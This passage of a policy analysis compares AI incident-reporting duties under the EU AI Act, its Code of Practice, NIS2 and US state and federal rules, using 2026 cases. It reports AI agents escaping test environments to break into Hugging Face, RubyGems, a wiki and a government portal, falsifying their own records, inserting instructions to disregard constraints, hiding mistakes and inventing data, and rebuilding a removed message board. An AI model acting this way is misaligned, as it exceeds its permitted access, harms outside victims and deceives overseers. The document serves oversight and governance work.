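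Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft. The comparison is a good one because test flights can also harm people on the ground. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release testing, through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but it could not override the exemption in Article 2(8) if a court read it broadly. California's law already covers unreleased models, so the change there would have to be to its definition of an incident.

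One objection is that a developer may run millions of attempts at a task during training, and in many of them the agent will try something it shouldn't. An authority does not need to hear about each one. Reporting might also discourage useful tests, since a company that doesn't look for dangerous behaviour has less to report. Arnold and Llerena see this danger in any duty that starts with a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for it, because the company could avoid the duty by assessing less.

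Both problems are smaller if the duty starts when an agent affects a system outside the developer's control. The developer would have to report the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, but not the failed attempts inside a closed environment. It could not avoid the duty by cancelling its evaluations, because an agent can also get out during training or ordinary office work. This rule would miss an agent that sabotages only its own developer, so the law would need a separate trigger for serious interference with monitoring or safety tests.

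### Tracing an agent to its developer

A duty on the developer works only if somebody can establish which developer's agent was involved. DW reported that Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. That could have meant any of several companies. In the RubyGems case, researchers publicly identified the agents as OpenAI's about four months after the event. GovAI recommends that laws require more reliable ways to tell which developer's agent did something.

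Agents could send an identifying label whenever they contact another computer, much as search engine crawlers do. This would help with agents that stray by mistake, as Google's model apparently did. It would be much less reliable with an agent trying to avoid its limits, which might drop the label or find a route that doesn't add one. METR found that agents had falsified their own records, which is a reason not to depend on anything the agents can edit.

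Logs of network traffic, kept where the agents cannot reach them, would be better evidence. A victim could give an authority the times of the attack and the internet addresses it came from, and the authority could ask every frontier developer to check its logs. This would be quick because there are only a handful of companies to ask, and a developer whose monitoring had missed the escape would learn of it from the request. OpenAI has said that it learned of the July breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

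Such requests depend on developers keeping the right records for long enough, and GovAI also wants laws to specify what data developers must preserve. The requests would not help when somebody runs a downloaded model on a private computer. An agent could also reach the victim through several other companies' machines, and the addresses would then point to those companies first.

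## Deadlines and the moment a company becomes aware

A reporting deadline usually runs from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that hasn't noticed what its agents are doing can't miss the deadline. The definition of awareness therefore matters as much as the number of hours allowed for reporting.

### From "without undue delay" to 24 hours

The NIS Directive required cloud providers to report "without undue delay", with no number of hours. A provider that reported after ten days could argue that it had needed ten days. NIS2 keeps the phrase, but the European Parliament and Council added three stages with fixed limits:

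- **Early warning**, within 24 hours of becoming aware. The provider states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.
- **Notification**, within 72 hours of becoming aware. The provider updates the warning and gives a first assessment of severity and impact. If it has them, it adds indicators of compromise, which are traces such as malicious files that help others recognise the same attack.
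- **Final report**, within one month of submitting the notification. This contains a detailed description, the likely root cause or type of threat, the measures taken so far and any effects across borders.

The first two deadlines run from the same moment, so a provider that sends its warning at the last minute has 48 more hours to prepare the notification. The CSIRT or authority can ask for an update at any point after that. If the incident is still ongoing when the final report is due, the provider sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of finishing its work on the incident.

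These limits are maximums. A provider that has the facts after two hours should not wait another 22.

The AI Act is closer to the 2016 rule. It requires frontier developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and only the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline under the Act.

### When a company counts as aware

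The preamble to Regulation 2024/2690 explains when a provider becomes aware of a significant incident. A provider may detect a suspicious event itself or hear of one from a customer, an authority, a journalist or anyone else. It must then promptly assess whether the event is an incident and how serious it is. It becomes aware when this first assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for almost the same test two months before the European Commission adopted the regulation.

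The clock therefore starts after the first alarm but before the investigation ends. Data protection law works similarly. According to HSF Kramer, a company has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, even if it has not finished investigating, and can supply missing information in phases.

The Code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of *its model's involvement* in an incident, rather than of the incident alone. Suppose a developer reads on Monday about a ruined power station and discovers on Friday that its model played a part. Its two-day deadline starts on Friday. This is fair to the developer, which had no reason to report somebody else's accident, but the authority may spend most of the week looking for the wrong cause.

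Signatories must also report reasonable suspicions, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the deadline runs from the suspicion. It probably should, because otherwise a developer could suspect its own model for weeks without facing one.

### Deadlines and contents under AI laws

The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. Fischer and Presta give the periods for the three American states.

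| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rights obligations | 15 days |
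| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

A developer has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, which seems odd. This is probably because an intruder may still be at work, while it takes time to establish that a chatbot contributed to a death. But the chatbot may be giving other people the same advice. California's 24-hour rule handles this better because it depends on the remaining danger, though it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

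The European Commission lists nine items for reports under the Code, and the first report must cover seven of them:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the developer's response
- any action the developer recommends to the authority

The root-cause analysis and details of any related pattern, such as a series of near misses, can come later. The analysis includes the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

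A developer that doesn't yet have an item records that it is missing. The law firm act legal says the duty is to report what is known. The Commission's template is meant for these staged reports, but the firm was surprised to find no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This small defect matters in practice because an official who finds the root cause blank needs to know whether the developer is still looking for it.

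California requires much less: the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later but does not have to. Developers normally have 15 days to submit this report, although it is hardly longer than the warning a cloud provider must send within 24 hours.

### A weight theft on one timeline

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model in March 2027. The developer has signed the Code, NIS2 covers it as a cloud provider, and it counts as a frontier developer in all three states. The theft meets the trade-secret test, and the developer uses all the time each rule allows.

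| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The intruder copies the weights |
| 15 March, 09:00 | A review of old logs reveals an unusual transfer, and the developer starts to assess it |
| 17 March, 15:00 | Engineers become reasonably certain that the transfer contained the weights, so the NIS2 and Code clocks start |
| 18 March, 15:00 | NIS2 early warning |
| 20 March, 15:00 | NIS2 notification |
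| 22 March | First report under the Code |
| 19 April | First update under the Code |
| 20 April | NIS2 progress report, because the developer is still working on the incident |
| 30 April | The developer finishes its investigation and repairs |
| 30 May | NIS2 final report |
| 29 June | Final report under the Code, if the incident counts as resolved on 30 April |
| 10 September | The developer learns that the thief used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient died |
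| 11 September | California's 24-hour report, if more lives are at imminent risk |
| 13 September | Reports to New York and Illinois |
| 20 September | Report on the death under the Code |
| 25 September | California's ordinary deadline |

The European authorities learn of the theft within days of the developer discovering it. The states learn of it almost six months later, because their definition doesn't cover a theft until somebody is hurt. Two of the states have a 72-hour deadline, but it does little good because it starts only after the harm.

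The developer took two days, from 15 to 17 March, over its first assessment. If it had taken two weeks, every European deadline would have moved back by about as much. The requirement to assess events promptly limits such delays, but an authority would need the developer's internal records to tell a careful assessment from a slow one.

It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because the thief still has the copy after the developer repairs its defences. On a strict reading of the Code, the developer might have to send updates every four weeks for years. NIS2 avoids most of this because its last deadline depends on when the company finishes handling the incident, whether or not the danger has passed.

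### How the rule would have worked in 2026

According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI said it became aware of the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, several days after the attack began. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents behind the attack were its own.

Under a rule like NIS2's, OpenAI's 24-hour notification period could not have started before 16 July, and would probably have started somewhat later, once OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test. The rule on outside tips would have helped, because a public post about an AI agent attacking a company gives every frontier developer a reason to check its logs. Signatories to the Code also commit to reviewing media reports, social media and incident databases. But an awareness rule alone does not address the days when OpenAI failed to notice hundreds of its agents at work.

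The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a much clearer case for a deadline. OpenAI waited about a month after discovering it to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to complete its investigation. A company can be reasonably certain that its agent has entered a government system long before it can explain how. Under NIS2's timetable, Australia would have received a warning within a day and a notification within three, and the final report would have been almost due when OpenAI first made contact.

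Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The timing of public disclosure shouldn't depend on a newspaper's inquiry. However, the delay isn't directly comparable with NIS2 deadlines, because NIS2 sets no fixed deadline for telling the public, and a company can inform an authority or the victims long before it announces an incident publicly.

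The Gemini intrusions also happened during a test that an outside laboratory was running, and the laboratory may have been able to see them before Google did. Under cloud law, a provider's contracts must, where appropriate, require suppliers to tell the provider without undue delay about incidents that threaten its security. AI developers could require the same of anyone who tests their models, and extend the duty to incidents that threaten other people's security.

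Researchers published their findings about the German wiki on Friday, 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). But Constantin notes that Reuters reported OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

A deadline that runs from awareness depends on whose knowledge counts. An engineer might understand an incident on Monday, the security team on Wednesday and the chief executive two weeks later. If the clock started only when the chief executive knew, a company could delay it by keeping senior staff uninformed. A law could instead start the clock when anyone responsible for security or safety reaches reasonable certainty. The regulation already requires cloud providers to have a simple way for employees, suppliers and customers to report suspicious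 events, which should shorten the delay before the security team learns what the engineer knows.

### Why a model's actions take longer to notice

A cloud outage is obvious, and the only question in the first hour is how bad it is. A model's unwanted action can look like ordinary work until somebody reads the record closely, and even then they may not be sure how to interpret it. For example, OpenAI and outside researchers still disagree about what the agents on RubyGems were trying to do.

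In September, OpenAI published six further cases from its own research and training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which models uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January without asking the user. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents all six as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months. If both accounts are right, the October upload went unnoticed for at least four months, even though the files were on the public internet.

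Some models made detection harder. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model, which used summaries of its earlier work to continue long tasks, added unauthorised instructions to them, including some to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. A reviewer who read only the finished work would probably have seen nothing wrong.

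Automated monitoring helps, but an alert only starts an assessment. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, advises treating an alert as "a concern to investigate". An alert can lack a reason, including for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep. Even a successful block does not confirm that the agent has stopped or that anyone has reversed its earlier actions. The business receiving the alert may not know what happened or whether it is over, so it is hard to call the business aware of an incident.

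Staffing can delay awareness too. Suppose a developer's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts a day and its staff can assess 800. After 30 days, 6,000 alerts are unread. If staff work through them in order, they won't reach a new one for seven and a half days. An agent could break into another company on Monday and trigger an alert within a minute, but the developer would not become aware of it until the following week. A law whose deadlines start at awareness should therefore also require developers to assess at least the most serious alerts within a set time.

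Victims have a similar problem. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a downloadable model on its own servers instead. Some victims couldn't do that and might take much longer to understand what had happened.

### Monitoring and record-keeping

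The annex to Regulation 2024/2690 requires cloud providers to look for incidents, so that becoming aware of one does not depend on chance. They must monitor their systems, automatically where feasible, and keep logs. Where appropriate, the logs should include network traffic in and out, access to systems, everything done from administrators' accounts, and each time somebody starts, stops or pauses a log. Providers must protect the logs from changes and, as far as feasible, keep the clocks on different systems synchronised. They must also check, independently of the systems they monitor, that the monitoring is working.

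Nearly all of this would suit a frontier developer. A record of stopped logs could reveal that a coding agent had switched one off, and synchronised clocks would help investigators match the developer's traffic with the victim's. But these logs mostly concern networks and accounts, so they can show that an agent contacted another company at 14:07 but not why. To find out why, investigators need the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and written reasoning, the exact version of the model, and a list of the tools it could use.

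The European Commission recognises in the Code that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer becomes aware of it, so signatories must have processes for keeping track of it in advance. They must keep documentation of the relevant information they gather for at least five years. But the Code sets no minimum period for raw logs that nobody has yet linked to an incident. If a developer deletes its agents' records after 30 days and hears from a victim after 60, there will be little information left to keep for five years. The cloud regulation has the same gap, because each provider chooses how long to keep its logs.

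GovAI recommends that laws specify what data developers must preserve, which would close this gap. Choosing the retention period is the hard part, because keeping customers' conversations for a long time is a privacy risk. Records of a developer's own agents in tests and training contain far less private information. A law could require developers to keep those records for a year or more and set a much shorter period for customers' data. The longer period would cover most of the 2026 incidents, which came from developers' own tests and training.

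Without such a rule, investigators depend on what the victim happens to have kept. The researchers who exposed the wiki takeover rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, which another site might not have kept.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for models that fail to follow human values and safety goals. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin describe three tracks:

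- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. These will generally be complex ones involving third parties.

OpenAI can issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think a case should be public and are overruled can take it to senior leadership. The framework favours disclosure even when a case's importance is uncertain, which makes it broader than any of the laws. None of the first six cases involved a death or a catastrophe.

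Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, close to California's 15 days. But this slowest track is for cases that involve third parties, who may need help quickly. The Hugging Face, Medicare, RubyGems and wiki incidents would probably all have been on this track. The six- and 12-day targets are for public disclosure, and there are good reasons to delay that in such cases, for instance if the victim has not yet fixed the flaw. Those reasons don't apply to a confidential warning to the victim or an authority.

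OpenAI handles its legal duties through a separate incident response plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists how it may learn of an incident, including through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. The company investigates the incident, repairs the damage and analyses whether it has to report. If it does, it gathers information from the investigation and sends it within the legal deadline. If staff worked strictly in that order, a complicated case would miss any 24-hour limit, and the Medicare delay suggests this is a real risk. It would be safer to start the reporting analysis as soon as staff have assessed how serious the incident is.

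The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change the targets or miss them without breaking a reporting law. According to Constantin, the company argued that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders can examine. Publishing cases helps provide that evidence, but outsiders can't see which ones OpenAI decided not to publish.

### Early reports and reliable ones

Early reports are more likely to be wrong. The first accounts of the Hugging Face breach described agents trying to steal test answers, and METR gave a different explanation about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI correctly identified the agents as its own from the start, which was what Hugging Face most needed to know. A first report can be quick and fairly reliable if it only has to include facts that a company can establish quickly, such as which systems an agent reached, whether the agent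 is still running and whom to call.

In the preamble to its regulation on financial firms' incident reports, the European Commission limits the initial notification to the most significant information, because the firm is still handling the incident. The time limit should be as short as possible once the firm has classified the incident as major. Starting the clock at classification gives the firm certainty, but also lets it decide when the clock starts. AI incidents are harder to interpret, so developers could take a long time to notify unless a second limit ran from the first alert.

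The Code requires something between a warning and a full report. A developer has only two days to describe the chain of events behind an infrastructure failure, though it can mark what it doesn't know. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient. Developers who expect officials to judge a first report like a final one will be tempted to wait until they know more. A separate short warning, due within 24 hours and with no root cause or recommendations, would reduce that temptation.

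Some of these warnings would be false alarms, but there are few frontier developers to send them. If ten developers each sent two unnecessary warnings a week, an authority would receive about 87 a month. One official, spending 15 minutes on each, could read them in about 22 hours. An authority that supervises thousands of cloud providers has more reason to worry about over-reporting.

Developers need more time for the final report than the one month that cloud law allows. A month is often enough to find out how an intruder got into a server, but METR's investigators still had open questions after their six days at OpenAI. The Code's limit of 60 days after the incident is resolved seems more realistic, as long as the developer keeps sending updates every four weeks and "resolved" is clearly defined.

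## What the authority does with a report

NIS2 sets out, step by step, what an authority must do after it receives a cloud provider's notification. AI laws mostly just name the body that receives reports and let it decide what to do with them.

### The path of a cloud notification

Suppose a cloud provider whose home country is Belgium finds an intruder in a storage service that a Swedish hospital uses. The provider sends its early warning to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), which is both Belgium's CSIRT and its main NIS2 supervisor.

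The CCB sends the provider initial feedback, within a day if it can. If the provider asks, the CCB must also advise on how to contain the attack and give further technical support. If the attack looks like a crime, the CCB explains how to report it to the police.

Because the incident affects Sweden too, the CCB informs the Swedish authorities and ENISA without undue delay, while protecting the provider's security and commercial interests. Sweden's CSIRT can then warn the hospital.

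The CCB may also tell the public, or require the provider to do so, if this would help prevent or contain an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. It has to consult the provider first but doesn't need the provider's consent. Belgium also includes the incident in the anonymised summary it sends to ENISA every three months.

The UK divides this work between two bodies. A cloud provider reports to the ICO, which passes the notification to the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre, which is the UK's CSIRT and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps the provider, while the ICO decides whether the provider broke the rules. A company might talk more freely to a body that can't punish it, but under this arrangement both bodies receive the first report.

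### From a light touch to regular supervision

Under the NIS Directive's light-touch supervision, an authority with evidence that a provider had breached the rules could demand information about the provider's security, including its written policies, and order it to fix any failings. The evidence could also come from another member state's authority. ENISA thought light-touch supervision should not stop an authority from using its full powers when a case required it.

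A provider's own report was one of the few things that could start a case, so a provider that reported nothing was unlikely to hear from the authority.

NIS2 gave authorities the power to inspect cloud providers above medium size, scan their systems for weaknesses and order regular security audits, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A significant incident can justify an extra audit. Authorities can also give binding instructions, set a deadline for repairs and appoint an officer to monitor the company for a time. Medium-sized providers remain under rules closer to the original NIS regime.

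Regular supervision of frontier developers would take fairly little work. If there were ten developers, an authority could visit each every three months with only 40 visits a year. An official who already knew how a developer isolates its tests would also understand a report of an escape much faster.

### Which steps carry over to AI

The first steps are easy to copy, provided the authority has somebody on call who can answer within a day. Forwarding is simpler in one way, because the AI Office covers the whole EU, so member states don't have to pass reports about models to one another.

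Identifying the affected countries is also harder for AI incidents. Cloud law does this through the provider's customers, but an agent can break into the systems of people who have never dealt with its developer. Victims in 2026 included a German wiki, an Australian government portal and an American code library. An AI authority therefore needs to find out who the victims are and check that the developer has warned them. NIS2's rule on informing the public could apply to AI almost unchanged.

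Anonymised summaries would work badly for frontier developers because there are so few of them. Thousands of companies fall under NIS2, so a summary that mentions an attack on a cloud provider reveals little about which one it was. If five developers report to an authority and its summary mentions several hundred agents attacking a platform, everybody in the industry will know whose agents they were. The authority could still publish the lesson from the incident, but it should assume that readers can guess the developer's name.

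### The equivalent of an attack indicator

A CSIRT's most practical output is information other companies can use the same day, such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the update that fixes a flaw. Some of this information has a close equivalent for AI models.

| What a CSIRT sends | Equivalent for an AI incident | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and files linked to an attacker | Addresses, accounts and message boards that escaped agents used | A CSIRT, from the developer's and victim's logs |
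| An update for a known software flaw | A repair for the test environment that the agents escaped from | A CSIRT or the software's maker |
| A description of the attacker's methods | A task that reproduces the behaviour | The developer, or evaluators with access to the model |
| Instructions for removing the attacker | Retraining, tighter permissions or withdrawal of the model | Mostly the developer |

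The first two rows are ordinary cybersecurity, and existing CSIRTs could handle them now. The third requires people who evaluate models, because it involves writing tasks that reliably bring out the reported behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, an authority could have told other developers that agents given impossible tasks had looked for the scoring system, and sent them a similar task to try on their own models.

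The last row is the weakest part of the comparison. A software update works on every computer that runs the same program, but a change in training that improves one company's model may do nothing for another's. If a developer keeps its model's weights private, only that developer can retrain the model. In the first hours, an authority can usefully ask whether the developer has stopped the agents, which is roughly equivalent to a cloud provider disconnecting a server.

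Incident responders are still working out the details. In May 2026 Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, spoke at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The abstract published by NIST (2026) argues that every phase of the usual response plan needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. More than 400 people took part, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for advanced AI.)

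The AI Office has some of the expertise needed to handle incident reports. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety and that ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity. The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission, their specialities include model evaluation, cyberattacks and developers' own security. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026. National authorities can also ask the panel for help, under rules published on EUR-Lex.

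Most of the panel's members work in academia, so they are better placed to interpret an incident than to take urgent calls at night. If an agent escapes, a CSIRT and the AI Office should probably respond jointly, with the CSIRT tracing the agent's connections while the office asks the developer about the model. But the AI Act's incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models does not oblige the office to pass a report to a CSIRT.

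### The AI Office's first requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents.

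Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the Commission's requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later mentioned security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments that they can't break out of. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said that some providers had not received requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

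A "simple" request still requires an answer. Virkkunen said before August that once the office had its full powers, developers would have to answer its requests for information and give it access to models where necessary.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises without having verified. Both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, though the account doesn't explain what was missing. If this is right, it is good evidence that an authority needs the power to ask its own questions, because a company that volunteers documents also chooses which ones to send.

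Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the EU as "investigating" both companies. That is fair in the everyday sense, but under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission opens formal "proceedings" when it is considering a fine. Article 5 lets it use its other powers, including requests for information, before then, so a request doesn't open proceedings.

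The AI Office is known to have sent requests for information, but nobody has reported formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc describes the Commission as preparing formal investigations, which suggests that it had not yet opened any.

The Commission has much stronger powers in reserve. When it evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including to the weights and servers, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record its tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. A CSIRT, whose role is mainly to help, has no comparable powers.

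### Who receives reports in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review these reports and may also review reports from the public. It may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. The law does not require the office to reply to the developer or help with the incident. When lives are at imminent risk, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police.

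New York's reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has received reports of cyberattacks from those companies for years, so it should at least know how to run a reporting system. Illinois will have its own reporting channel.

The federal system is still taking shape. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the task force, will build an early-warning system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate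 "delayed notification".

In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a system that relies on early warnings from developers would have done little to shorten it.

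The day after the task force's meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. It uses the term "control incident" for a significant action that an agent takes without being told to, and that breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. An action can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a system would be in a cybersecurity incident.

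This definition handles unintended model actions better than the cloud and state rules do. It would cover the agents at Hugging Face and probably the model that filed visa forms, without anyone having to prove malice, deception or catastrophic risk. It couldn't be the only trigger in a law, because it excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions for the agent to read, and an authority would want to know about those too. It also lets the developer judge what counts as "significant".

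The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that companies can send information about incidents and near misses to NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an agency that helps American organisations deal with cyberattacks.

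CISA is the closest American equivalent of a CSIRT, but according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), CISA has no role in the task force. If Michael's system bypasses CISA, a hacked company and the developer of the agent that hacked it could report to different parts of the government.

The plans also lack a legal basis, since the task force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*) and its first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But Michael has promised to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative companies (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Companies that fear him may well submit reports, but they won't know exactly what they have to report or by when.

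In November the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to describe AI-powered attacks against them without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) reports that the American law supporting the sharing of cyber information was due to expire in December.

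### One incident, several reports

In the EU, a single incident can trigger duties under several laws. Suppose a developer has signed the Code of Practice and counts as a cloud provider. An intruder exploits a flaw in the developer's downloadable coding program, gets into the developer's servers, and copies customers' conversations and a model's weights.

| Rules | Recipient | What the recipient most needs to know |
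|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The home country's CSIRT or competent authority | How the intruder got in and who else is at risk |
| Data protection law | A data protection authority | Whose personal data the intruder took and what could happen to those people |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A CSIRT and ENISA, through a shared platform | Which flaw the attacker is using and when there will be a fix |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | Which model the intruder copied and what it can do |

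The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 2026, so this overlap is recent. The four reports have different deadlines, and the same few engineers would have to supply the facts for all of them.

Under NIS2, if an authority learns of a security failure that could involve a personal data breach, it must inform the data protection authority. This doesn't excuse the company from making its own report.

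The Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. ENISA would run it, and a company could use it to meet its reporting duties under NIS2, data protection law and the rules on finance, digital identity and critical infrastructure. Each authority would receive the information relevant to it. The proposal still faces negotiations with the Parliament, so for now the developer in the example would have to file each report separately.

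As proposed, the entry point would not cover the AI Act's duty for general-purpose models. Adding it seems worthwhile, since there are few developers and the basic facts are the same. But the reports shouldn't become identical. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments should harmonise cyber reporting by tying it to public policy purposes, and the four recipients in the table have different ones. A common first page with a separate annex for each authority would save time and still give the AI Office the information it needs.

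A shared system would also put details of unrepaired flaws and stolen models in one place. It would be safer if it delivered the reports and kept no copies.

### Confidentiality and sharing

A report is most useful when it explains what failed, which is also the information a company least wants others to read. The AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before forwarding them.

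Confidentiality has limits once a case begins. If the European Commission sends a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, the developer can see the evidence against it. The company gets redacted documents, while a few outside lawyers and experts can read nearly everything in full under strict terms. Anyone who supplied documents voluntarily is taken to have agreed to this, so a hacked platform that hands over its logs should expect the developer's lawyers to read them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. This access is fair to a company facing a fine, but victims ought to know about it before they send anything.

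Information sharing between countries is less developed for AI than for the cloud. NIS2 requires member states to inform one another, while the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Negotiating such an arrangement during an incident would take too long. But the first warning to a country like Australia need only cover which system is affected, whether the agent is still active and whom to call, and little of that is secret.

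Other developers rarely need the name of the company or victim, but they need to know which safeguard failed and how to test their own. GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's channel reaches only its members, so a public authority could add most by sending the same alert to developers outside the Forum.

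### Independent investigation

A developer that investigates its own incident has the best access to the evidence but an obvious interest in the conclusion. GovAI recommends that laws require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, a requirement the EU regime lacks.

METR's work on the Hugging Face breach is a good argument for letting the authority choose the investigators and set the scope. It corrected the early explanation of what the agents were trying to do, but it took place only because OpenAI agreed to it, and it left out matters an authority would probably have wanted to know about, such as OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence. If the authority were in charge, the developer could not leave out the awkward parts.

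Independent investigators may be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to investigate an AI agent have tested models for a developer. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must consider contracts they have had with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, ownership and resources. These ties do not automatically exclude an expert, which seems right for such a small field, as long as the ties are public.

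These experts would also evaluate a model for the regulator that can fine its developer. Aviation keeps accident investigators separate from the bodies that punish airlines, so that pilots and engineers will talk to the investigators. The AI Office has no separate investigative branch, and a permanent one might have little to do because there are so few serious incidents a year. The authority could start more cheaply with a standing list of investigators it could send in within days.

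"Sufficiently serious" would also need a definition. The rules could require an investigation whenever a developer's agents have broken into outside systems and the developer can't explain why within a month. If each investigation cost about as much as METR's, companies of this size could afford several a year.

### Checking the repairs

GovAI also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, and someone to check that they carry out those plans. Cloud supervisors can already do this under NIS2 by setting a deadline and ordering an audit. Signatories to the Code describe their response to an incident in their reports, but they can describe a repair without completing it. Under the federal practices, developers should verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, since a model that was still running rebuilt the agents'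 message board within two days of the board's removal.

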